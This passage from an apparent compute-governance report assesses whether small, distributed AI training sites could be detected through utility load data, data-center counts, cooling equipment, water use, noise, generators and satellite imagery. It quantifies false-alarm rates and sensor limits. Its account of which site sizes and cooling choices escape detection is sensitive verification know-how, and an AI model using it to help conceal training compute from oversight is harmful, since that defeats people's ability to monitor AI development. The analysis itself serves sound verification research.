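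However, a building that is open all night does not necessarily have a flat load. Hospitals do most of their operations, cooking and laundry by day, and hotels are busiest in the morning and evening. In the survey's lighting question, only 64,000 buildings were classed as always open with no off hours. Their average draw is 82 kilowatts, close to that of a small training site.

Supermarkets are an intermediate case. LED Lighting Supply puts refrigeration at nearly 40% of the energy that food stores use. If an average store draws 114 kilowatts on average, with 40% of that running constantly for refrigeration and the rest used only during 16 opening hours a day, it draws 46 kilowatts at night and 148 by day, a load factor of 77%. The true figure is probably a little lower because refrigerators work harder on hot afternoons. A training site's load factor is near 100%, so a utility could tell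 the two apart from a monthly bill.

The hardest buildings to rule out as training sites are those whose main equipment never stops. Koopmanschap and Barten list data centers, cryptocurrency mines, refrigeration-heavy buildings, telephone exchanges and factories with continuous processes. A telephone exchange is probably the closest match to a small training site, because it is also a room full of electronics with steady cooling. Cold stores are close too, though their load rises in warm weather or when workers bring in goods that need chilling.

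The number of US customers with loads this flat is unknown. The survey counts 69,000 buildings with large cold-storage areas and 116,000 with a data center of some kind, but the groups overlap, and in many of these buildings the steady equipment is a small part of the total load. An estimate of around 100,000 flat-load customers of all sizes seems reasonable, though it could be several times too high or too low.

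### Counts of data centers

Data centers are the most important look-alikes because a test that detects computing equipment would not rule them out. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) contains the estimates that governance researchers use most often. It estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 have one above 0.1 megawatts, both as 70% confidence intervals.

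Pilz and Heim could not find a complete list, so they built the first range in two stages. For the largest data centers, above 100 megawatts, they started with the 84 sites that four companies report (17 for Meta, 24 for Google, 29 for Amazon and 14 for Microsoft). They assumed that 80% of these, or 67, were above 100 megawatts. They added half as many for China and some more for other companies, for an estimate of 140, with a range of 110 to 225. They checked this against the average power draw of all data centers together, about 45,000 megawatts. If sites above 100 megawatts account for no more than half of that, and each draws 100 megawatts on average, there can't be more than 225 of them.

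The second stage is weaker. Pilz and Heim infer about 400 data centers of 10 to 100 megawatts, with a range of 225 to 1,100, from the estimate for the largest sites, and they cite one industry expert who found the order of magnitude plausible. The total of 335 to 1,325 comes from adding the lower ends of the two ranges and then the upper ends. This makes the combined range wider than a true 70% interval unless both estimates err in the same direction.

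Pilz and Heim give three reference points for the number of data centers above 0.1 megawatts. Statista lists just under 5,000 data centers. Datacenters.com lists about 2,200 colocation data centers, which rent space to other companies for their hardware, and 451 Research lists more than 8,500 colocation and wholesale facilities. Pilz and Heim scale these last two figures up to 5,500 and 21,250, assuming that such facilities make up 40% of all data centers. The Statista figure and the scaled Datacenters.com figure are below Pilz and Heim's own range. But they expect the estimates to miss many data centers, especially in China and among small "enterprise" facilities, which companies own and run for themselves.

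EIA's building survey supports the suspicion that lists of data centers miss many small facilities. Pilz and Heim estimate that the United States has about a third of the world's data centers, or 3,300 to 10,000 above 100 kilowatts. Based on respondents' answers, EIA's survey puts the number of US commercial buildings with a data center in 2018 at 116,000. It also lists 1,237,000 buildings with a server closet, some of which may be in both groups. Buildings with a data center draw an average of 182 kilowatts, including lights, air conditioning and everything else. Most of the data centers inside them must therefore be well below 100 kilowatts, which is why lists of data centers leave them out.

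Later counts are higher for large sites and inconsistent for small ones. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* reports the number of large facilities run by the biggest cloud and internet companies at the end of 2024, which had doubled in five years. Pilz and Heim write that "hyperscale" usually refers to data centers above 10 megawatts. If most of Synergy's sites are that large, their number is close to the top of the 2023 range, even without large colocation data centers or government sites.

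TechnologyChecker's *Data Center Market Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) cites a directory that counts data centers of all sizes, with 4,184 in the United States, 515 in the United Kingdom, 514 in Germany and 369 in China. The count for China is almost certainly incomplete, since Pilz and Heim's estimate that China has 20% of the world's data centers implies 2,000 to 6,000 there. Such directories mostly list facilities whose operators want customers, so they are least useful for the sites an observer would need to find.

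No source gives a direct count of data centers at 1 megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten can only place the number between Pilz and Heim's other two figures, 1,325 and 30,000 worldwide. All these counts are based on capacity rather than actual draw. In their check, Pilz and Heim assume that large data centers use about half their capacity, so the bills of a facility rated at 1 megawatt may show a draw of only about 500 kilowatts.

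### Shared halls and small AI data centers

Colocation complicates the comparison between buildings. Pilz and Heim estimate that colocation data centers house 30–50% of all computing hardware. Customers of these data centers rent anything from part of a room to a whole building. If a developer rents space for 100 kilowatts of servers in a 5-megawatt hall, the utility's meter shows only the hall's total. The building is openly a data center, and its load was already flat before the developer arrived. An observer would need the landlord's records of each tenant's power use. These are accurate because landlords bill for power, but no utility or building survey collects them.

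Small AI data centers could become another group of facilities that resemble the sites used for divided training. Lorica (2026), in *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers*, discusses a proposal to build forty 25-megawatt sites instead of one 1-gigawatt campus, in the hope of using spare capacity in the existing grid. He expects such sites to suit inference best, since operators can send each request to whichever site has room. But he also reports that the company Core Automation trained a model of about 32 billion parameters across sites in the United States and Asia, over a 25-gigabit connection, and claimed slightly better results than its baseline.

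If many companies build such sites, an observer will find AI chips, heavy cooling and a large steady load in places where no one is hiding anything. Even a visit might not show whether a site is used for training, because the same servers can do inference one month and training the next. Lorica gives no count of small AI data centers, and there may be few so far. Local grids also limit where they can go. In one simulation he cites, two sites in San Francisco totaling 11 megawatts exceeded a transformer's capacity, and in another, a 25-megawatt site near Houston had spare power at night but almost none on summer afternoons. An observer looking for sites of this size can therefore concentrate on places where the grid has spare capacity, but a 100-kilowatt site can go almost anywhere.

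### False alarms and the base rate

Suppose 100 training sites are hidden among 100,000 ordinary customers with similar loads, and a test of power records flags 90% of the sites and 1% of the ordinary customers. The test finds 90 sites and raises 1,000 false alarms. Only about 8% of the 1,090 flagged customers are training sites, even though the test classifies about 99% of all customers correctly.

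The share of real leads depends on the base rate as much as on the test:

share of real leads = (d × S) ÷ (d × S + f × B),

where S is the number of sites, B the number of ordinary customers, d the share of sites that the test detects and f the share of ordinary customers that it wrongly flags. Halving f to 0.5% would raise the share to 15%. Detecting every site instead of 90% would raise it only to 9%. For rare targets, avoiding false alarms improves the list of leads far more than catching the last few sites does.

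A second test helps a great deal if it is independent, meaning that an ordinary customer flagged by the first test is no more likely than any other to be flagged by the second. If it is as accurate as the first and the observer keeps only customers that both tests flag, 81 sites and 10 ordinary customers remain. Of these leads, 89% are real, but the observer misses 19 sites rather than 10. If the observer instead keeps every customer that either test flags, the list includes 99 of the sites but also 1,990 false alarms.

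Real tests are rarely independent. A cold store that looks suspicious because its load is flat will also look suspicious on a test for high power use per square foot, since the same refrigeration causes both. With a correlation of ρ between the errors of two equally accurate tests, the share of ordinary customers that both wrongly flag is

f² + ρ × f × (1 − f).

The same formula, with d in place of f, gives the share of sites that both tests detect.

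| Tests | Sites found | False alarms | Share of real leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Two tests, ρ = 0 (independent) | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Two tests, ρ = 0.1 | 82 | 109 | 43% |
| Two tests, ρ = 0.5 | 86 | 505 | 14% |
| Two tests, ρ = 1 (always agree) | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

A correlation of only 0.1 between the errors of two tests multiplies the false alarms by eleven. This matters for the common advice to combine power records with overhead images. A building that must remove a lot of heat around the clock tends to have both a flat load and conspicuous cooling equipment, whether it holds computers or frozen food. The two tests would therefore make the same errors on cold stores, exchanges and ordinary data centers, which are the customers an observer most needs to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten call the two kinds of evidence independent, but this is true only in the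 sense that different instruments collect them.

Smaller sites also produce more false leads, because more buildings resemble them. If the same single test were applied to whole bands of the building survey, a run divided among 500 sites of 37 kilowatts would yield 450 real leads and about 12,800 false ones. A run divided among 100 sites of 180 kilowatts would yield 90 real leads and 1,880 false ones. With 100 sites of 2.4 megawatts, there would be 220 or fewer false leads, so at least 29% of the leads would be real, before counting factories. All three cases assume a 1% error rate, which no published test of power records achieves on ordinary buildings.

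Tests whose results depend on different causes would be closer to independent. A cold store and a telecom exchange may both have flat loads, but neither is likely to appear in a record of AI chip sales. Checking flat-load customers against chip buyers would rule out most of them in one step, though it would leave openly operating AI data centers on the list.

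## Cooling equipment, water use and waste heat at small sites

An observer without chip sales records or a utility's files can still look at the outside of a building, where most of the cooling equipment stands. Small sites use different types of cooling equipment from large ones, as well as less of it. Below a few megawatts, operators usually choose equipment that many ordinary buildings have, and much of it uses no water.

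### From the chip to the outside air

In an air-cooled server, a metal heat sink draws heat off the chip, and fans blow room air across the heat sink. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb of 165 to 170 cubic feet of air per minute for each kilowatt. At that rate, 100 kilowatts of servers need about 8 cubic meters of air a second, and the air warms by roughly 10 degrees Celsius as it passes through them. An indoor cooling unit then transfers the heat from the air to water or a refrigerant.

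In most larger buildings, the water flows to a chiller, which works like a refrigerator. It compresses a refrigerant vapor until the vapor is hot enough to give up its heat. An air-cooled chiller stands outdoors and blows air across the hot coils. A water-cooled chiller stands indoors and sends the heat through a second water loop to a cooling tower, where fans draw air past a spray of water and some of it evaporates.

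The chiller's own electricity also becomes heat. If it removes Q kilowatts from the building and moves R kilowatts of heat for each kilowatt of electricity, the heat that reaches the outside is

Q × (1 + 1 ÷ R).

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give an R (heat removed divided by electricity used) of 4 for a large air-cooled chiller on a 35-degree day and about 7 for water-cooled chillers. Removing 1 megawatt of heat from a computer room therefore releases 1.25 megawatts outdoors with the air-cooled chiller and about 1.14 megawatts with water-cooled ones.

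These amounts are small compared with sunlight. A warehouse roof of 2,000 square meters receives nearly 2 megawatts of sunlight at noon on a clear summer day, and a 100-kilowatt site inside adds about a twentieth of that. Unlike the sun's heat, the site's heat leaves through a few exhausts and continues at night and in winter, when most air conditioners are off.

### Equipment at three sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten write that arrays of cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers are economical only at sites above 5 to 10 megawatts. The manufacturers' designs they consulted for 1-megawatt sites use air-cooled chillers. They write that a 100-kilowatt data center in a shipping container has two to six small cooling units, each connected to an outdoor condenser that looks like part of an ordinary air conditioner.

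The table also gives the number of US buildings with each type of equipment and the amount of office space that would need as much cooling. The office figures assume one ton of cooling (3.5 kilowatts) per 350 square feet, a common rule of thumb.

| Site | Typical equipment | Capacity of one large unit | US commercial buildings with this type | Offices with the same cooling capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
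| 10 MW | Cooling towers, with water-cooled chillers indoors | 7–8 MW per tower | 3% have a cooling tower | 1,000,000 square feet |
| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 2–3.5 MW | 3% have a central chiller of any kind | 100,000 square feet |
| 100 kW | Packaged or split air conditioners | 100 kW per split unit | 43% have packaged units | 10,000 square feet |

A single chiller can cool a 1-megawatt site, according to manufacturers' specifications. Trane's *High-Performance Chillers for High-Density Data Centers* (2025) lists air-cooled chillers of up to 3 megawatts, and Johnson Controls offers one of up to 3.5 megawatts. An operator would probably install at least two so the site could keep running if one failed.

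The type of equipment is only a rough guide to a site's size. Trane's *1 GW AI Factory Reference Design* uses air-cooled chillers for a campus a thousand times larger than the site in the middle row of the table. By contrast, Modelon's *Data Center Chiller Setpoint Optimization Using AI and Physics-Based Simulation* describes a model of a 1-megawatt AI data center, adapted from a Schneider Electric design, that has a cooling tower. Some large data centers have neither. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a 48-megawatt Microsoft design that draws filtered outside air through the server rooms, moistens it on hot days and blows it out through the roof.

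### How unusual the equipment looks

EIA's *Cooling towers in commercial buildings* (2024) reports cooling towers on 43% of buildings larger than 200,000 square feet and on about 3% of the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an array of towers would look unusual on a building of 2,000 square meters (21,500 square feet), which is enough floor space for 10 megawatts of AI hardware.

Most buildings with cooling towers are smaller than 200,000 square feet, although only 3 percent of buildings below that size have one. EIA's *Table B4. Census region and division, number of buildings, 2018* (2021) counts 49,000 buildings above 200,000 square feet, and about 21,000 of those have towers. Three percent of the 5.87 million smaller buildings is about 176,000. Many of the smaller buildings with towers are probably still much larger than 21,500 square feet.

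The capacity of its cooling towers would reveal the 10-megawatt site. An office of 21,500 square feet needs about 215 kilowatts of cooling, so the site would have about 46 times the capacity needed by an office of the same size. This is close to the figure from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who write that modern data centers produce more than 50 times as much heat per square foot as an office.

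The same comparison weakens Koopmanschap and Barten's claim that a chiller plant on a small or mid-size building is unremarkable. EIA's *Table B7. Building size, floorspace, 2018* (2021) shows that 48% of the floor area in buildings over 500,000 square feet is in buildings with central chillers, but only 4.5% in buildings of 10,001 to 25,000 square feet. If a similar share of the buildings in the smaller class have chillers, there are about 44,000 of them. Few would need a megawatt of cooling, which is enough for 100,000 square feet of offices. An observer who can estimate both cooling capacity and floor area may therefore notice a 1-megawatt site in a 20,000-square-foot building, though a hospital or a food plant could have a similar ratio of cooling to floor area.

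At 100 kilowatts, even the cooling capacity looks ordinary. The 180-kilowatt site in the earlier warehouse example stood out for its electricity use per square foot, but its cooling equipment would be no larger than that of an office of the same size. The office needs its full capacity only on the hottest afternoons, while the site uses its equipment all the time. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to find out how much the equipment runs, which a photograph doesn't show. The contrast would be clearest on cold winter nights, although supermarkets and cold stores would also be rejecting heat then.

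### Newer hardware and liquid cooling

Packaged and split air conditioners suit servers of the H100 generation better than the newest racks. According to Uptime Institute, cooling units along the walls of a room generally work for racks of up to 20 to 25 kilowatts, about the rated power of two H100 servers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Nvidia's GB200 rack draws about 120 kilowatts and relies entirely on liquid cooling, with cold plates attached directly to the chips. The Vera Rubin racks that followed in 2026 draw around 200 kilowatts, so even one produces more heat than room air can readily remove.

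Liquid cooling also changes the outdoor equipment. If the chips can be cooled with warm water, a dry cooler may be enough. This is a large radiator with fans that blow outside air across sealed pipes, and it needs no refrigeration as long as the water is warmer than the air. The largest units that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe remove up to 2 megawatts of heat with more than 20 fans, or roughly 100 kilowatts per fan. At that ratio, a Vera Rubin rack would need two or three fans on a roof or concrete pad. Supermarkets use similar outdoor units to remove heat from their freezers.

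Some liquid-cooled sites need more than a dry cooler. Researchers at NC State University model liquid-cooled data centers with chillers and cooling towers, equipment that bypasses the chiller in cool weather, or dry coolers, depending on the water temperature the racks accept. Warmer water also reduces the number of chillers at sites that still need them. MSP Channel's *Johnson Controls releases second data centre reference* reports the manufacturer's claim that raising the water temperature in a gigawatt-scale design cuts the number of chillers by 27%.

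### The water balance

Water absorbs about 2.45 megajoules per kilogram when it evaporates at ordinary outdoor temperatures. A megawatt is one megajoule per second, so removing 1 megawatt by evaporation takes

1 ÷ 2.45 = 0.41 kilograms of water a second,

or about 35 cubic meters a day. Removing 100 kilowatts takes 3.5 cubic meters. These figures are slightly high for a real tower, because some of the heat warms the passing air instead of evaporating water.

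Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so the operator drains some of the tower's water before they form scale and must replace that water too. If E is the water evaporated and the minerals reach c times their concentration in the supply, the tower needs E × c ÷ (c − 1) in total. With c at 4, a common value, the total is 47 cubic meters a day for each megawatt.

Adding the heat from a water-cooled chiller raises water use to about 54 cubic meters a day per megawatt of computing, or 2.2 liters per kilowatt-hour. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give more than 2 liters per kilowatt-hour for large data centers with such chillers. Johnson Controls claims a similar figure for its gigawatt design, which, according to MSP Channel, saves over 12 million gallons a day by doing without cooling towers, or about 45 cubic meters per megawatt.

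A US household uses roughly 1.1 cubic meters of water a day. A 1-megawatt site with a cooling tower but no chiller would use as much water as about 40 households, or a hotel with around a hundred rooms, but as much electricity as 800 households. Water use is therefore a much weaker signal than electricity use. A 100-kilowatt site would use only as much water as four households, and its use would be unusual mainly because three-quarters of the water would not return to the sewer. Some water utilities let owners of cooling towers meter this loss and deduct it from their sewer charges, and claiming the deduction would create a record of the tower.

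Most 100-kilowatt sites would not consume water for cooling. Packaged air conditioners, air-cooled chillers and dry coolers circulate refrigerant or water in sealed pipes, and outside air carries the heat away. An 18-megawatt run in one building with cooling towers would evaporate about 640 cubic meters of water a day, enough to make it a major customer of a small town's waterworks. A hundred air-cooled sites sharing the run would together consume almost no water beyond what their staff used for drinking and washing.

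Water use per kilowatt-hour varies too much, even among large operators, for water bills to indicate how much computing a site does. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report 0.20 liters per kilowatt-hour for Meta, an average of 0.3 for Microsoft and more than 1 for Google. Microsoft's own figure is above 2 near Phoenix, where its data centers evaporate water for much of the year. Some sites also spray water on the incoming air of a dry cooler or chiller only on hot days, so their water use can jump in July and stop in October.

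### Efficiency at small sites

Cooling without water usually takes more electricity. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* notes that data centers that use water on site can often achieve a lower PUE. This is one reason to expect a small site with air-cooled equipment to give off more heat per unit of computing than a large campus.

Surveys support the expectation that smaller sites have a higher PUE, but they don't cover the smallest sites. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an industry average of 1.52 and finds that new, large facilities routinely achieve 1.3 or lower. According to Uptime Institute's *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size* (2025), the survey asks operators about the biggest data center they run, so the average describes fairly large facilities. A few racks in a warehouse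 would rarely be an operator's biggest data center, and their PUE could be well above 1.52.

The companies with the largest campuses have a better power usage effectiveness (PUE) than the survey average. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put Google and Meta at around 1.1, and Microsoft and Amazon at around 1.15. These companies design their own buildings and servers, run the servers warmer and use outside air when they can. A small operator that buys standard equipment has fewer ways to save energy.

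The earlier example, a 90-day run on 12,200 H100s, has an IT power of about 13 megawatts, based on the measured server power. In one large data center with a PUE of 1.1, the run draws 14.4 megawatts. Divided among a hundred small sites with a PUE of 1.52, it draws 19.9 megawatts, so it uses 38% more electricity and releases 38% more heat. Each small site draws 199 kilowatts, which is 1/72 of the large data center's power instead of 1/100. These figures exclude any extra computation that low-communication training needs, which could increase the total much more.

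The gap may be smaller than 38% for a new site. Many of the facilities that raise the survey average are old, so part of the gap comes from age rather than size. A small site with liquid-cooled racks and a dry cooler has no compressor to power for most of the year. Small sites also avoid a problem at very large ones, where rows of chillers draw in one another's hot exhaust. MSP Channel reports Johnson Controls' claim that countering this effect saves 20 megawatts of peak power at a gigawatt-scale site, or about 2%.

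PUE can also mislead an observer who compares different cooling methods. Server fans normally count as IT equipment, so replacing them with liquid cooling lowers the IT power and can raise the PUE, even if the building's total draw falls. An observer who estimates total power from the number of chips has to allow for this, but one who reads the total from a meter does not.

### Estimating power from fans

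Outside observers can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a model for doing this at large AI data centers. Epoch's researchers collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical relationships between cooling capacity and features visible in overhead images. For an air-cooled chiller, the main feature is the number of fans. For a cooling tower, the model also considers fan diameter and can use the floor area of the whole unit.

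The researchers identify the type of equipment, estimate the capacity of one unit and multiply by the number of units. Two further steps give the power:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE.

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies, so the model does not count it as heat from the computers. Peak PUE is the ratio of total power to IT power at full capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information.

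At a Google data center in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts at the industry's standard rate of 3 gallons a minute for every 4,396 watts. The two figures agree closely, but both describe how much heat the towers could remove under nominal conditions, not how much heat Google produces there.

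Cooling capacity can be well above actual use. At the Google campus that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues examine, 28 tower sections serve about 200 megawatts of computing, or around 7 megawatts each. Epoch AI's estimate for Omaha is 15 megawatts per fan. The fans may differ in size, and some sections may be spares, so an observer who applied one campus's figure to the other could be wrong by a factor of two.

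Epoch AI says its model's estimates could be off by the same factor in either direction, because a unit's capacity depends on how the operator runs it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an earlier version of the documentation, which attributed the error to the choice of fan speed. The errors Epoch AI has seen in practice are smaller, with estimates between 77% and 118% of reference values from other evidence. It expects four out of five estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. The 77% to 118% range probably makes the model look more accurate than it is, since the researchers adjusted the model using the same reference data.

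Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. The researchers' cooling-tower model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling units turned out to be air-cooled. The model does not cover standard Amazon data centers, which have no obvious fans outside.

Epoch AI built the model to estimate the power of campuses it had already found through news, permits and pictures. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher there, told 404 Media that the group focuses on cooling because it is a very useful clue to power use when other information is scarce. The group mostly prioritizes data centers with the most computing capacity, but acknowledges that many facilities below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount.

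The method would be less accurate at a small site even if every fan were visible. At the building in Abilene, Texas, each chiller has 24 fans, so missing one changes the estimate for that chiller by 4%. The whole cooling plant at a 100-kilowatt site may have only one fan. Spare equipment also distorts the estimate more at a small site. One spare alongside ten working units adds 10% to the apparent capacity, while one spare alongside a single working unit doubles it. A larger problem is that the model converts fans to power without determining what produced the heat, so it would give a plausible data center estimate for a cold store with the same fans.

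### Fan noise

People nearby may hear a site's fans before anyone measures its heat. At the same distance, N equally loud fans are 10 × log₁₀(N) decibels louder than one fan, so 100 fans are 20 decibels louder. In the open, the sound level falls by 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so the distance at which it drops to a given level grows with the square root of N.

On open ground, the noise from a fan unit with a sound power of 90 decibels would fall to 45 decibels, a typical nighttime limit in residential areas, about 70 meters away. The combined noise from a hundred such units would fall to that level at about 700 meters. Walls, traffic and wind would change both distances, and manufacturers sell quieter fans.

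The area affected by fan noise grows in proportion to the number of fans, so a hundred one-fan sites disturb about as much land in total as one site with a hundred fans. Dividing the run therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people who hear the fans, and may increase it if the small sites are in towns. But each group of neighbors would hear something like the equipment behind a supermarket. A complaint could bring an inspector, who would measure the noise at the property line and have little reason to ask about the computers.

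### Backup generators

Large data centers usually have rows of diesel generators, which Epoch AI uses to tell data centers apart from warehouses and factories. Owners normally need air-quality permits for the generators, which often list their number and capacity. If the generators can carry the full load, their combined capacity provides an independent estimate of the site's power. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, and increasingly so at the largest AI data centers.

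A small site has one generator instead of a row of them. EIA counts 580,000 US commercial buildings with engine generators, about a tenth of the total. Among buildings over 500,000 square feet, those with generators account for 70% of the floor area, compared with 12% among buildings of 10,001 to 25,000 square feet. A generator behind a small building is therefore somewhat unusual, but clinics, grocery stores and telephone exchanges often have one. Air-quality rules in many places exempt a single small engine or require only a simple notice.

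The lack of a generator is only weak evidence that a building isn't used for training, because a training program can resume from its last checkpoint when the electricity returns. The developer loses some work and may delay the other sites, but this could cost less than buying and maintaining a generator at every site.

### Cooling-tower registers

Public-health authorities keep records of cooling towers because the warm water can harbor Legionella, the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, and the fans can spread them in fine droplets. New York City began requiring owners to register their towers in 2015, after a deadly outbreak in the Bronx. Britain has required owners to notify the local authority since 1992, and Germany introduced similar requirements in 2017.

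Cooling-tower registers are unusual because they depend on a building's equipment rather than its electricity use. A 1-megawatt site with a tower has to register in New York City, though it is far below the 50-megawatt thresholds for grid connections. An inspector may also visit to check the water treatment. But the register also covers offices, hospitals and apartment buildings, and an inspector checking for bacteria has no reason to ask whether the heat comes from chips or from tenants. Most 100-kilowatt sites would never appear in the register because they would use air-cooled chillers or sealed dry coolers, which have no open water to spread Legionella.

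## What satellites and aerial cameras have found

Researchers have used overhead images to identify many data centers above about 10 megawatts. There is little published evidence on smaller sites. One classifier missed all four smaller sites in its sample, and the larger surveys didn't look for them. Each pixel in a public satellite's thermal image averages over too wide an area to show waste heat from a small site's cooling equipment.

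### One classifier and four missed sites

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier that judges whether a building seen from above is a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. The smallest was a small university cluster. Based on this test, they write that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts and might fail below that size. They add that a single analysis can't establish the smallest detectable size.

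Four misses say little about the true detection rate. A classifier that recognizes half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The highest detection rate p that is compatible with the result at the usual 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)⁴ = 0.05,

which gives p = 53%. The boundary is also vague. No site in the sample had a capacity between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the results would look the same if the classifier began to fail at 4 megawatts.

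Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many sites the perfect score above 10 megawatts covers. The true detection rate could be as low as 74% if there were ten sites, or 94% if there were fifty. They also don't give a false alarm rate. If the classifier mistook 1% of other buildings for data centers, it would flag about 59,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States.

The misses fit what is known about cooling equipment, which becomes smaller and more ordinary at about this size. But a university cluster often occupies one room of a larger building, where no overhead camera could show it to be a data center, whatever its cooling. In the earlier calculations, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days draws 24 megawatts at each of ten sites or 2.4 megawatts at each of a hundred. The classifier's record is encouraging for detecting the 24-megawatt sites, but the classifier found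 nothing in the size range of the 2.4-megawatt sites.

### Recognizing a data center and searching for one

A much larger test used free images with less detail. Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bench CLS*, assembled 18,756 images of infrastructure on seven continents, taken by the European Sentinel satellites with pixels 10 meters wide. They tested whether image-recognition models could sort the images into ten types, including airports, solar farms, substations and data centers. The best model reached an F1 score of 77.6% on data centers. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged images that are correct, with recall, the share of true examples that the model finds:

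F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Only airports and train stations scored higher. The best model was trained on 1.7 billion ordinary web pictures rather than satellite images. Ten-meter pixels are too coarse to show fans or generators, so the models probably recognized large roofs and their surroundings.

These scores measure how well a model can identify the type of a known facility, not how well it would search a country for one. Each image was 600 meters wide and centered on a piece of infrastructure. The ten types did not include warehouses, supermarkets or cold stores, the buildings that an observer would most often confuse with a small site. The data set also required a footprint of at least one pixel, or 100 square meters, which excludes a data center in a shipping container. The labels came from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit, and Guthrie and colleagues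 did not check them worldwide.

Dividing the land area of the contiguous United States into squares of the same size would produce about 21 million images. A model that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce about 21,000 false leads, at least twice the 3,300 to 10,000 data centers above 100 kilowatts that Pilz and Heim's estimates imply for the country. Many buildings would also lie across the edges of the squares, making them harder to recognize.

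### Surveys that looked for large campuses

Epoch AI maintains the best-known public survey of AI data centers from overhead images. In November 2025, according to 404 Media, it covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By November 6, 2026, Epoch AI put the figure at 45%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. A few very large campuses can account for much of the covered capacity, so the percentage is a poor guide to the share of all sites the survey includes.

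Epoch AI found most of these sites through company announcements, news, databases and social media rather than by scanning images of the ground. Its researchers then use images to locate and study the buildings. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked there for freshly cleared land and compared the new buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while examining a nearby Meta campus in Ohio. They use free Sentinel images to date when land was cleared and roofs were built, and buy sharper images to count the cooling units.

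Epoch AI looks for a combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A 100-kilowatt site would lack two of these features, because it needs no substation and has at most one generator. Even some large sites lack visible cooling. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans, yet each can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

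The rules of Epoch AI's survey leave out most small sites. The survey favors large capacity and, with some exceptions, includes only sites that began operating in 2024 or later. *Data centers* describes the survey's subject as the world's largest AI data centers and counts buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they share an owner or operator.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is narrower still. It studies xAI's Colossus campus in Memphis and one that the company Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. It finds inconsistencies between the companies' announcements and the images, which is a good argument for using images to check official timetables. But it is limited to data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. The report reasonably expects that smaller ones may occupy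 existing buildings and lack clear visual signs, but it doesn't test this. Neither survey searched for small sites, so neither has shown that they are invisible from above.

Commercial satellites can easily photograph a small site's cooling equipment, but it would look like an ordinary air conditioner, so image quality is unlikely to be the main obstacle. According to the Federation of American Scientists, pixels of 50 centimeters are enough to identify most features of a large data center, while identifying the fans on air-cooled chillers requires pixels smaller than 30 centimeters. A condenser of 10 square meters, about what a 100-kilowatt site might have, covers 40 pixels at 50 centimeters and 111 at 30 centimeters. Aircraft can also photograph the walls at an angle, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that these images still show only the outside of the building.

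Small sites may also give an observer fewer changes to notice. Building a new campus takes months of earthworks, which are visible even in coarse images. Installing a few racks in an existing warehouse may add only some equipment on the roof or beside a wall, much like the new air conditioners that thousands of buildings get every week.

### What a thermal camera receives

Every surface emits infrared radiation, and warmer surfaces emit more. Most thermal cameras on satellites record wavelengths between about 8 and 14 micrometers, where the atmosphere is fairly transparent. Warm air is also nearly transparent at these wavelengths, so the camera records the coils and casing of a cooling unit but hardly any of the hot air its fans blow out.

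The air blown through a condenser carries away almost all the heat. Near 27 degrees Celsius, a surface radiates about 6 more watts per square meter for every degree it warms. A condenser with 10 square meters of surface facing the sky, 15 degrees warmer than its surroundings, radiates about 900 extra watts upward. A unit of that size may be removing 100 kilowatts from the building, so less than 1% of the waste heat leaves as radiation that an overhead camera could record. A thermal image therefore measures surface temperature, not the flow of heat. With faster fans, the same unit could remove the same heat at a lower temperature and look fainter.

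Turning radiation into temperature also requires assumptions. Bare metal emits poorly and reflects the cold sky, so a metal roof or casing can appear much colder than it is. Moisture in the air also absorbs part of the signal. *HeatMat* (2026), which simulates surface temperatures in cities, compares its results with an image of Detroit taken by Landsat, a series of US government satellites. The warm and cool areas matched well, but the absolute temperatures differed. The paper attributes some of the difference to missing corrections for the instrument, the atmosphere and the surface materials. The contrast between two neighboring roofs is usually more reliable than the measured temperature of either.

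### A warm condenser in a wide pixel

A thermal camera records one value for everything inside a pixel. If a warm object covers only part of it, the average rises by

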